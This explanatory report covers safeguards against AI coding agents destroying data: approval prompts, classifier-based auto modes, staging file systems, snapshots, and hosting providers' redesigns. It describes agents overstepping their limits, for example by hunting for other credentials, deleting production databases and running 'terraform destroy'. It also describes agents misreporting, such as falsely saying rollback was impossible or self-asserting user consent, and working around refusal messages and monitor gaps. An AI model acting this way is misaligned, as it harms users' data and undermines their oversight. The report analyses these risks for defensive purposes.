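Salerno and colleagues asked 107 respondents about permission requests, and 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". About 69% said they were less likely to grant requests to delete than other requests, and 23% said they would never grant them.

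Careful code review does not seem to carry over to approval prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of code changes, were more careful about destructive commands, perhaps because they are used to having something concrete to check.

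Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot show whether the knowledge or the habit came first. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be sensible, so not all of the 64% are making a mistake.

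### One dangerous prompt in 200

Suppose the shop's agent asks for approval to run 200 commands a day, one of which would destroy something. Let r be the share of prompts the owner reads carefully, and d the chance that careful reading reveals the danger. If the dangerous prompt looks like the others, she cannot single it out for careful reading, so her chance of catching it is r × d. The table is based on the assumption that reading a prompt carefully takes 15 seconds.

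| Prompts read carefully | Reading time per day | Caught if the prompt makes the danger plain (d = 1) | Caught if it does so half the time (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 minutes | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 25 minutes | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 10 minutes | 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 2.5 minutes | 5% | 2.5% |

If a developer is asked to approve one dangerous command a day and catches half of them, she has about a 3% chance of getting through a five-day week without approving one. Few developers face a dangerous command every day, but seeing them less often would not improve her chance of catching each one. It might reduce that chance, because she would read prompts for months without finding anything dangerous.

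Asking for approval less often can therefore provide better protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks five times with one whose reviewer has reached the three-hundredth routine approval. The second guard nominally provides more oversight, but by then the reviewer is approving requests without checking them and approves a harmful action along with the rest.

The testers' results suggest a limit to what shorter sessions can do. If the testers had blocked 17% of dangerous commands during the first 50 prompts of a 200-prompt session and 5% after that, they would have averaged 8%. Cutting the session to 20 prompts would have raised that average to about 17%, provided the dangerous command was still among the 20. Fatigue can explain the drop from 17% to 5%, but not why fresh testers missed five dangerous commands in six. Shorter sessions would not prevent those early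 misses, though clearer prompts or higher stakes might.

### A second model in the user's place

Vendors have responded to approval fatigue by prompting users less often. Codex prompts users only for commands that need to leave the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code used to require approval for every file write and shell command by default, so a user could not start a large task and walk away.

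Auto mode, introduced in March 2026, replaces most of Claude Code's confirmation prompts with a classifier's decisions. Tools that cannot change anything run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later in Git. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier unless a narrow rule set by the user already allows them. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow almost any command, because they would let the riskiest actions bypass the classifier.

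The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter, tuned to err towards blocking, either allows an action or flags it. The same model then reasons at length about flagged actions before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which therefore cannot influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

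In one of the cases Anthropic built auto mode to stop, an agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching for other credentials. The PocketOS incident started in a similar way, but Crane was using Cursor, so auto mode would not have applied.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions started by a program or run under the configuration for American health-privacy law still begin with manual approval.

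OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions at the edge of the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, this agent receives the planned action and the recent context, and can approve a risky action if the user has authorised it clearly enough. OpenAI's documentation lists what the agent should block, including destructive actions with a significant risk of irreversible damage.

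### How often the judging models are wrong

A judging model can let a dangerous action through or block a harmless one. The table shows how many dangerous actions each check caught. The tests used different actions, so only the first two rows are directly comparable.

| Check | What it had to stop | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One clearly dangerous command each | 13.6% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The same commands | 89% |
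| Claude Code auto mode, earlier test | 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped | 83% |
| Claude Code auto mode, tested by Apollo Research | Artificial attacks inserted into real sessions | 93% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases in which an agent oversteps | 90.3% |

Anthropic reports that its classifier missed 17% of real oversteps. The sample had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A shop owner who asks for a tidy database could run into the same problem.

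In a sample of 10,000 actions by Anthropic's own staff, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, which would be less than one a day at 200 actions a day. The newsletter Claw Times relays OpenAI's figures for Codex, including the 90.3% in the table. In one internal sample, the reviewing agent examined 720 requests to leave the sandbox and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way in four of those cases and stopped for the user in three.

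Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Another model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The auto mode figure would also be lower if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor issues.

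Independent tests are scarce. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, ran its attacks for Anthropic, which used some of them to strengthen the classifier and then published the result. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of the firm's 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results are weak evidence about mistakes made without an attacker. They also show little about how well the checks work, because the latest Claude models almost always resisted with every check turned off.

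The only independent comparison of people with a judging model is less favorable to the model. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group approved every action by hand, another relied on automated review, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for deleting, spending, sending and reading private information. Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than approval by hand and 14.5 points less than automated review. Approval by hand therefore blocked about six points more than automated review, a difference that could be due to chance.

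That does not contradict Anthropic's experiment, because eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone much and Yan's prompts described each action in words. Standing rules did badly because people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of the overreach when prompted. Yan also cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous, a weakness Anthropic found in its own classifier.

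### A safeguard abandoned or replaced

Anthropic concedes the main objection to auto mode, that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. A shop owner may know that a folder named "old" holds her tax records, but the classifier receives only her messages and the agent's commands, which may not mention it. The classifier and the agent may also miss the same problems, since both run on models from the same company. A person asked to approve a deletion at least has the chance to stop it. Salerno and colleagues found that 22.4% of respondents refuse blanket permission and prefer to decide each time. People with this preference would have to change a default that stops asking.

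The newsletter Resilient Cyber takes the opposite view, that the approval rate shows human review had already stopped being a meaningful check. On that view, auto mode should be compared with what users actually do. A quarter of interactive sessions started with no confirmation prompts, and for those users auto mode adds a check.

The disagreement is about how many users read the prompts. If the 47.7% who say they do are right, the new default removes a working safeguard for almost half of users. If users behave like the testers, it removes very little. The experiment is better evidence than the survey, so the second possibility fits long sessions of routine work. It fits less well when a single command could erase a live database, because a user who sees one such prompt a month isn't tired of them. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems. Users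 can do this without bringing back the other 199 prompts, because auto mode applies their own rules before the classifier, except for very broad permissions, which it suspends.

### Gates in the agent's program and in the service

All these gates are in the harness, so they cover everything the agent does from that program, both on the laptop and on remote services, and can check an action against the user's request. But they protect a company only from agents that run in that harness, and only while the user leaves the gates on. They also have to judge remote actions from outside the service. A prompt in Crane's editor could have shown him the word "volumeDelete" and an identifier, but not that the volume held his customers' bookings.

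An approval step in the service that holds the data could have shown him that. Railway's server could look up what the identifier referred to, so Railway could have asked him to confirm deleting the production database and its backups. Such a step would apply to every agent, script and person using the token, regardless of their harness or its settings. It works only if a person has to approve through a channel the agent's credential can't access, such as a message to the owner's phone. Railway chose to delay deletions instead.

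The service also receives only a valid token and a request, not the task, so it cannot distinguish a deletion the owner ordered from one the agent chose on its own. Developers' scripts create and delete test databases all day, and asking for confirmation each time would cause the same fatigue as the harness's prompts. Asking only about live data would be better, but that depends on the customer having labelled it correctly.

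On a laptop, the closest thing to such a service is the file system, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. YoloFS, built by Zhong and colleagues, puts a gate there. Its rules apply to files and folders, so they hold whichever command the agent uses. When a command tries to access a file or folder that no rule covers, the prompt names it and shows whether the command would read or change it. The user's answer can become a rule for the rest of the session. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as with their usual safeguards, and interrupted the user less.

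YoloFS can prompt users less often because it holds the agent's changes until the user accepts them. It prompts mainly for irreversible actions, such as reading a secret. The user still has to review the held changes at the end. A list of altered and deleted files is easier to judge than a raw command, but someone who has stopped reading prompts may not read a long list either.

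## Snapshots and undo

Separate environments, planning modes and prompts work by preventing destructive actions. Recoverability is the ability to restore the earlier state after one happens. With it, the teapot shop's owner can get the orders back if the agent empties the orders table.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for exact restoration. A backup or version history must hold the earlier state in full. The person who wants it back must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. PocketOS failed the second condition because only Railway could reach the copy used to restore its database.

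It is often unclear whether an action meets these conditions. With help from AI, Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on MCP servers by how far a user could undo their effects. They put 115 in the most severe class, which includes anything deliberately sent to outsiders. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the originals, and in 67 of the others he judged the action harder to undo. When a vendor labels an action "reversible", a careful reader might therefore disagree.

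### Replit's checkpoints

Replit automatically saves a checkpoint at points such as when its agent finishes a feature or is about to attempt a fix for a serious fault. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, each contains the project's files and installed packages, the conversation with the agent, and the contents of the database. The customer can return to any checkpoint with one click, and can go forward again if she has not made new changes since going back.

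Saving these together prevents mismatches. Suppose the shop's agent splits the customers' "name" column into a first name and a surname, and the owner dislikes the result. If she restored only the code, it would look for a column that no longer exists. If she restored the code and the database but kept the conversation, the agent would continue from a record showing the column already split. Replit used to leave the database out of a rollback unless the customer selected it. In Replit's newer *Data recovery*, the files, the development database and the agent's memory all roll back together.

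Duplicating every file at every checkpoint would be slow. In *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, Brewster and Chávez describe a system that copies a project almost instantly. Replit first built it to help developers collaborate and experiment. Such a system stores files in blocks and keeps a list of the blocks that make up each project. A snapshot copies the list and shares the blocks with the current project. When the agent edits a file, the system writes the changed part to a new block and updates the current list, while the snapshot's list still points to the old block. Deleting a file removes its entries from the current list only. Each snapshot therefore takes up little more space than the changes made since the last one.

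A checkpoint rollback does not change the live database, which has to be restored separately. By default, Replit keeps seven days of database history, and the customer can restore to any second in that period. To reduce storage costs, she can shorten the period to six hours or turn the history off. The owner who approved dropping the phone column and discovered the mistake two weeks later would be too late to restore it, unless she had also kept daily backups for longer.

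Even within the window, restoring live data removes valid changes made after the restore point. If the agent damages the orders at 9 a.m. and the owner notices at 3 p.m., going back to 8:59 erases six hours of new orders. Replit warns that after restoring to one point, a customer can go back further but not forward, so the owner should export the day's orders before restoring.

### What users know about undo

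A rollback restored Lemkin's data, although his agent had told him it could not work. Replit had already released checkpoint previews and a "time travel" feature two months earlier, according to its *May 16, 2025* (2025). Lemkin later told Fortune that, with what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

According to Plushcap's summary of Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, the company then improved its agent's ability to consult documentation before answering. It also listed checkpoints and rollback among its new safety features, although a rollback had just helped its best-known customer recover.

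The right answer to Lemkin's question has changed since the database was split in two. An ordinary rollback no longer restores the live records, but a separate restore can, so an agent that mentioned only the first fact would be correct but unhelpful. The safest way for a customer to learn what undo covers is to delete a made-up record from a spare app and try to recover it, first in development and then in production.

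Users can also expect too much of undo. Claude Code saves the state of files before each of the user's prompts, and the user can rewind to any of the session's 100 most recent checkpoints. Anthropic states that this covers only edits made with Claude's own file tools. Rewinding does not reverse changes or deletions made by shell commands, or most edits by subagents, the helper agents to which Claude hands part of a task. It also skips files that are links. Claude Code normally deletes a session's saved copies after about 30 days. The Reddit developer could not have recovered his files this way, because a clean-up script had deleted them.

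### How YoloFS holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's ordinary file system, to undo changes to any file the agent can reach, whichever command made them. For example, if a shop's agent runs a script to clear out old logs and the script also deletes the product photographs, YoloFS is meant to be able to restore them.

The script runs without a prompt, and the original files stay where they are. YoloFS marks the logs and photographs as absent in its own map, so the agent sees the project without them. If the script had edited a file, YoloFS would have saved the new version separately and shown that to the agent. The researchers call this staging.

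When the command finishes, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent notices that the photographs are missing, it can return to the snapshot from before the command and clear the logs another way. YoloFS also keeps the abandoned version in case going back was a mistake.

YoloFS still requires confirmation before the agent reads a secret, because a later review would come too late. The owner can change the rules at any time during the session, so she doesn't have to predict at the start what the agent will need. Zhong and colleagues call this progressive permission. At the end she reviews the overall changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit changes or alter the rules.

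### Tests of YoloFS

The researchers also tested Claude Code with YoloFS on the 11 small projects with hidden destructive effects. Without YoloFS, the agent had damaged ten of them. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, though nobody had told it to look for any. In one task, a lint command, meant to check code for faults, deleted two files. The agent reasoned that this "seems unusual for a linting tool" and undid the deletion.

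In the other three tasks the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal for a deployment. Another replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and the agent judged the new settings safe. The real files were still intact in all three cases, so a user could have rejected the changes. The researchers did not test human reviewers, so it is unknown whether a user would have done so.

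A missing file is easy to spot in projects this small. An agent in a large project might get a list of 3,000 changed files after one build and overlook the two that matter. A large enough error would still stand out, such as the Reddit developer's tens of thousands of unexpected deletions. He could not have used YoloFS, though, because it runs only on Linux and he was on Windows.

The location of the files affected how often an agent interrupted the user during the 112 routine tasks, such as copying a file or searching a folder.

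| Setup | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task | Inside the project | Outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary Claude Code came from work inside the project, where YoloFS never interrupted the user. Codex interrupted just as rarely because its sandbox lets commands change the project freely, but it would not have kept the originals of files that a command deleted. The comparison may overstate YoloFS's advantage somewhat, because each task was a single operation and the researchers told every agent to use shell commands, which Claude Code usually asked about at the time.

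In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS ran as fast as the ordinary file system, except for the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files at the end.

### What undo cannot bring back

A leaked secret does not meet the third condition for exact restoration. If the shop's agent copies a payment key into a public web page, the owner can delete the page, but anyone who has read the key still has it. She can repair most of the damage by canceling the key and issuing a new one, but she could not do the same for customers' home addresses.

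An email that has reached its recipient has the same problem. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into those that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those that can only be compensated for, and those that can't be remedied at all. A sent email belongs to the third group, because the sender can follow it with a correction. The paper studies users who change their minds halfway through a task, but a user who discovers a mistake is in the same position. Once the email has gone, a better model can't fully undo its effects.

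They express how exposed a task is as a ratio:

ρ = (tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse) ÷ (all tools available)

If 15 of an agent's 20 tools are in the first two groups, ρ = 0.75. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a task of n steps will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n steps with unavoidable costs, which is 10 steps in a 40-step task. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, but agents mostly read data. The ratio also ignores how much harm each step can do. The shop's agent might take 39 harmless steps and then email all 4,000 customers the wrong price.

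Their more useful suggestion is to redesign the tools, for instance by delaying irreversible steps. If the shop held every outgoing email for an hour, the owner could cancel a bad one instead of sending a correction. Few researchers have worked on this kind of undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back changes, and even fewer covered undoing effects in the outside world.

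Backups can be lost along with the data they protect, as happened to the ones Crane could see. A Git history on the same computer can be lost too, as happened to the Reddit developer. A copy on another service prevents this if the agent has no credential that can delete it there. Even then, Git does not track files outside the project or files the user has told it to ignore, which are often sensitive or very large, as Zhong and colleagues point out.

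A restore can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file that someone else had later edited. The first put back the saved file, which restored the original text but erased the other person's paragraph. The second restored the file only if nobody had edited it since, which protected the later work but left the agent's mistake in place. The third merged the versions, which worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits for a person to settle. In a database, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent started, so a simple check would have found nothing wrong.

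Restoring data also does not undo the disruption caused while it was missing. PocketOS eventually recovered its data, but by then its customers had spent a Saturday renting out cars without their booking records. For a business like PocketOS, the speed of a restore matters almost as much as whether it works.

### More freedom, sold as more safety

Anthropic's *Enabling Claude Code to work more autonomously* introduced checkpoints in September 2025 and presented them as a reason to hand over more work. Users could "pursue more ambitious and wide-scale tasks" because they could always go back to an earlier state of the code. Replit likewise tells customers that checkpoints allow "fearless experimentation". Catasta (2025), in *The 3 Pillars of Autonomy*, describes the company's problem as building an agent for people who cannot evaluate its technical decisions, without making them supervise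 it. Undo suits these customers particularly well because they can see that a page is broken and go back, even if they could not have judged the database command beforehand.

Vendors can therefore remove prompts and describe the product as safer, and they may be right. Let p be the chance of a destructive mistake per action, and u the share of those mistakes that the customer can fully undo. The expected number of lasting losses over n actions is then n × p × (1 − u). If undo covers 80% of mistakes, a customer can give the agent up to five times as much work without expecting more lasting losses than she had without undo.

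That calculation assumes that u stays the same as the agent gets more freedom, which is doubtful. Longer and more ambitious tasks are more likely to involve publishing, sending messages and changing remote systems, which are the hardest actions to undo. Users may also overestimate u from the start. In the same announcement, Anthropic assures users that they can always go back, then immediately notes that checkpoints do not apply to shell commands.

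## How database and hosting companies redesigned their products for agents

Claude Code's checkpoints cannot reverse a change on a remote server, so the company that hosts a database has to provide a way to undo changes to it. Until April 2026, Railway let customers undo a volume deletion made in its web dashboard, but not one made by a program through its API.

### An interface built for scripts

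As Abdelwahab describes it, Railway's API ran any operation that an authenticated program called. Suppose the teapot shop's developer has a script that creates a test database every night, runs her tests on it and deletes it. She chose what to delete when she wrote the script, and it has done the same thing every night since, so Railway can reasonably treat a request with her token as her decision. A confirmation prompt would only break the script, because nobody is awake to answer it.

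An agent can send the same request when nobody has chosen the database, and the server cannot distinguish the two cases. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going. Most of the agents in Zhong and colleagues' reports kept going.

Scripts contain mistakes too, and tired people paste the wrong identifier into a command, so the problem is older than Railway's contrast suggests. But agents make it more likely that a destructive request reaches the server before anyone has looked at it.

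### Railway's changes after PocketOS

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, a week after the PocketOS deletion, gives that incident as the reason for its main change. When a program deletes a volume through the API, Railway now performs a soft delete, which hides the data at once but erases it only after 48 hours, the same wait that already applied in the dashboard. The customer can cancel the deletion during that time. Abdelwahab writes that Railway now delays deletion of the volume's backups too.

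A customer called sungkhum started a thread on Railway's forum titled *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* A reply on the company's behalf explained that, under the old arrangement, deletions from the dashboard had a grace period but the API used a separate operation without one. Railway therefore needed only to extend the grace period to API deletions. Meanwhile, one customer in the thread had added a second backup system to their project.

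Railway was slower to correct its instructions. In August 2026, its *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still said that deleting a volume would permanently remove it and all its data. That warning would give an agent good reason to be careful. But an agent that deleted a volume anyway might tell the user that the data was gone, as Replit's agent told Lemkin, and the user might believe it and lose part of the 48 hours available to restore the volume.

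The token's excess access was also part of the problem. Railway already offered scoped tokens, which work only in one workspace, project or environment, but Abdelwahab admitted that the easiest way to create a token produced one with more access than the work required. He promised that Railway would review the process.

A narrower token might not have saved PocketOS, though. Abdelwahab describes these tokens as differing in where they work, and he mentions no limit on what they can do there. Crane wanted his token for managing web domains, which presumably pointed to the live system. He would then have needed a token for the production environment, which could probably have deleted the production volume too. A token that could only change domains would have stopped the agent, but Railway grants permission for particular actions only through its login route for outside apps, which it did not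 design for a developer's own command line.

Railway's post also lists protections that already existed. The dashboard collects a customer's changes in a list and applies them only when the customer clicks a button to deploy. Railway's own agent, which is built into the dashboard, holds its destructive operations for the same review. Administrators can hide an environment's settings and logs from ordinary members, or turn on "Guardrails" that block members from certain actions. The two Guardrails available at the time covered public web addresses and connections, not deletion. None of these protections applied to Crane's agent, because it called the API directly with a token for the whole account.

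Abdelwahab would prefer agents to use Railway's MCP server. The user logs in through a browser and picks the workspaces and projects that the agent may reach. The tokens expire quickly and are never stored in a file. He writes that because the server offers only a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is too strong, because the tools confine only an agent that has no other way to reach Railway. Crane's agent also had a shell and could read a file with a token in it.

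Railway has gone furthest in its command-line program, which won't let an AI agent run the command that deletes a file inside a volume. The documentation lists no such restriction on the command that deletes a whole volume, and that command has an option to skip confirmation. The larger deletion may have less protection because a deleted volume can be restored for 48 hours and a deleted file perhaps cannot. An agent that writes its own request to the API, as Crane's did, bypasses both commands.

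### Neon's branches and restores

Neon hosts databases that run Postgres, a widely used open-source database program. Its customers can create a branch, a quickly made copy of a database that they can change without affecting the original. Suppose the shop's agent needs to split customers' names into first name and surname. The change works on fifty invented customers, but some of the 12,000 real ones have only one name, and the new code may crash on them. On a branch, the agent can try the change on all 12,000 records, find the failure and delete the branch.

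Gilbane's *Databricks to acquire Neon* (2025) reports the companies' claim that Neon can start an isolated database in half a second or less and copy data as well as structure, "so experiments never disturb production". Production is protected as long as the agent has only the copy's address. The copy also gives the agent real customers' personal details unless the owner has them disguised first, which Neon offers to do.

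Neon's other mechanism undoes changes to the live database. Postgres writes every change to a log before applying it, and Neon keeps that log for a set period. According to Neon's *Which databases help recover from accidental data deletion?*, a customer can choose a moment before the mistake and return the database to it within a few seconds, and the address stays the same, so the app needs no new settings.

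Neon also saves the state from just before the restore as another branch. If the agent damages the orders at 9 a.m. and the owner restores the database at 3 p.m. to its state before the damage, she can copy the six hours of new orders back from the saved branch. On Replit she would have had to export them before restoring. Neon says in a comparison with its rivals, last checked on 23 September 2026, that Amazon's service restores into a new database that customers must then connect to their app, and that Supabase's takes the project offline during the restore. Neon has an interest in that comparison, but the difference would matter to a company like PocketOS, whose customers were waiting at rental counters.

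How far back a customer can restore her data depends on what she pays. The free plan keeps six hours of history. Paid plans keep one day by default, which the customer can extend to a maximum of 7 or 30 days, depending on the plan. Neon charges for the stored history and advises choosing the shortest period that covers the time it usually takes to notice a problem. That time is hard to estimate for a fault nobody has had yet. An owner who notices after two weeks that her customers' phone numbers are missing could recover them only if she was on the plan that allows 30 days and had already extended the setting.

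The log doesn't help someone who deletes the whole project, which has a separate recovery period according to Neon's *History window*. Since 19 December 2025, customers have been able to restore a project within seven days of deleting it, with its branches, settings and addresses (Neon's *Project recovery, 100 Free plan projects, and MCP quick setup*, 2025). The announcement mentions accidental deletion but no specific incident. Neon's *Recover a deleted branch* describes a similar function, still in beta, for single branches. Deleted snapshots can't be recovered, according to Neon's *Backup & restore*. Customers on paid plans can also mark a branch as protected, which prevents anyone from deleting or resetting it, or deleting the project that contains it.

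The same December announcement introduced a command that makes it easier to connect agents. The command creates a Neon API key, sets up Cursor, VS Code or Claude Code to use it, and saves it on the developer's computer to avoid repeated browser logins. The announcement doesn't describe the key's permissions. Four months later, Crane's agent found a saved key for another company's API, and Railway began to advertise an MCP server that leaves no keys on disk.

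### Supabase's limits on its MCP server

Supabase also hosts Postgres databases, including the one that Claude Opus 5 emptied in July 2026. Its MCP server gives an agent tools to run any database command, change table structures, and create or pause projects. According to Supabase, the user can restrict this in three ways by adding parameters to the server's address:

- A read-only setting runs every query as a database user who cannot write. The database itself then refuses a deletion, however the agent words it.
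- A project setting confines the agent to one project and removes the tools that manage the account.
- A features setting chooses which groups of tools the agent gets.

With the first two, the shop's agent could find the order that crashes the checkout but couldn't delete it or look at the owner's other projects. But the user has to add them. An earlier copy of the guide, Snap's *Supabase MCP Server*, warns that the agent can reach every project if she selects none.

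No famous incident prompted these limits. In early July 2025, before the deletion of Lemkin's database, Willison quoted Supabase recommending read-only access to a single project to prevent "unintended changes". Supabase now puts more weight on never connecting the server to production data, and advises customers who must do so to use read-only mode. Its discussion of risks is mostly about prompt injection, which is still dangerous with a read-only agent because the agent can read secrets.

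Supabase also offers branches through the server on paid plans, and labels them experimental. The same group of tools includes one that merges a branch, which moves tested changes into production. An owner who wants to approve merges herself would do better to withhold the whole group from the agent and create the branch by hand.

None of these settings would have helped in the July incident, because the agent reached the live database through Prisma, not through the MCP server.

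### Prisma's consent step

Prisma had introduced a safeguard for agents eleven months before that incident. On 27 August 2025, Prisma (2025) announced that version 6.15.0 could recognise when an agent such as Claude Code, Cursor or Replit's was running it. The safeguard mainly concerned this command:

`prisma migrate reset --force`

Prisma's reset command deletes everything in the database and rebuilds the tables. The "force" flag skips the confirmation question. If an agent runs the command, Prisma refuses and prints instructions for the agent. According to Prisma's *reset*, the agent must explain what it was trying to do, warn that the data will be permanently lost, find out whether the database is for development or production, and ask the user for consent. If the user agrees, the agent sets the variable PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION and runs the command again.

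A weakness of Prisma's safeguard is that the agent sets the variable that records the user's consent. Prisma cannot tell whether the user agreed, and one Cursor customer denied giving an approval that his agent had claimed. Sundarani (2026), in *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md So Your Agent Handles the Database*, recommends a written rule that the agent must never approve its own actions, but an agent can ignore that rule. He also points out that the safeguard covers only Prisma's own commands, so an agent can still delete a table through another program.

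It is unclear whether an incident prompted the safeguard. Burk (2025) introduces it in *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* by remarking that AI coding tools are "sometimes too powerful". The safeguard appeared about six weeks after the deletion of Lemkin's data, which suggests a connection but doesn't establish one.

The safeguard did not stop the July incident because the agent ran a different command, one that compares database layouts. Two days later, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) cited the case and argued that warnings do not work on agents at all. Part of Madden's evidence is that when Prisma's older commands stopped because nobody was there to confirm, the error message named the flag that would bypass the check. A person might hesitate at that message, but an agent trying to finish its task treats it as the next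 step. Madden also cites a user's report that a request to change one field ended with 87 tables deleted.

Prisma 8 therefore removes the dangerous operations. It has no reset command. It plans changes by comparing two versions of a written description of the database, so it needs no shadow database and nobody can give it the wrong address for one. This would have prevented the July loss, given how it happened. When a change to a development database would destroy data, Prisma 8 lists the columns and tables affected, and an approval covers only those. With the older flags, an approval covered anything the command destroyed.

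Prisma 8 also records in each database which version of the description it matches, and a migration will run only on a database at the version it starts from. Madden claims that this stops a migration from running on the wrong database, but it does so only if the two databases are at different versions. For example, the live database and the development copy might both be at version 12 because the shop has just published. If the agent meant to try a migration from 12 to 13 on the copy but ran it on the live database, the check would not stop it from dropping the phone column.

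Madden blames the tools for these losses and absolves the agents. That goes too far, given how often Zhong and colleagues found the model at fault, and his company has an interest in the claim because it sells what it presents as a better tool. But he acknowledges that no tool, including his own, can stop an agent that holds the production password from opening its own connection and running any command. Prisma plans a service that takes a backup and then runs migrations for the customer, so that neither the customer nor her agent needs the password. Many projects will stay on older versions in the meantime. Releasebot's *Prisma Release Notes* (2026) shows Prisma still issuing release candidates of version 8 on 6 November, and Madden notes that version 8 lacks some features of version 7.

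### Deletion protection at Amazon

The large cloud companies added protections against accidental deletion years before coding agents existed. AWS's *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018) announced in September a setting for RDS, the database service of Amazon Web Services. While the setting is on, Amazon refuses to delete the database, whether the request comes from the website, the command line or the API. AWS's *Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion* (2018) announced in November that customers could keep a database's automatic backups after deleting it.

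Deletion protection and backups both depend on the customer's choices. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* explains that protection is on by default for databases created through the website, where anyone deleting one must type "delete me". On the command line, a single command can delete an unprotected database, skip the final snapshot and remove the automatic backups. Removing the protection takes one more command and doesn't interrupt the service. Amazon's support staff may be able to recover a database for up to six days after it is deleted.

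*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes a mistake made in February 2026, when a course organiser who writes as alexeyondata was moving a website to Amazon. He was using Claude Code and Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services according to a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a state file. He had changed computers and left this file behind, so Terraform began creating duplicates of services that already existed. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old state file across and told the agent where it was. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one without his noticing. It then had difficulty deleting the duplicates one by one, and decided it would be cleaner to run "terraform destroy".

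That command removes everything in the state file, which by then listed his live course platform. It deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later. He now pays about 10% more for a faster support plan and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

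He switched on deletion protection the day after the loss. The feature had been available for more than seven years, but it is on by default only for databases created through Amazon's website, and he managed his with Terraform. With protection on, "terraform destroy" would have failed when it reached the database. He concedes that anyone can still turn the protection off from the command line, but expects the extra step to prevent accidents.

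This protection would certainly help against a script, which stops when a command fails, but an agent may look for a way around the refusal. His own agent had just switched methods because the first one did not work, and GPT-5.6 Sol often did the same in OpenAI's tests. The protection is much stronger if the agent's credential can't turn it off. Amazon's permission rules allow this because they specify which actions a credential may take as well as where.

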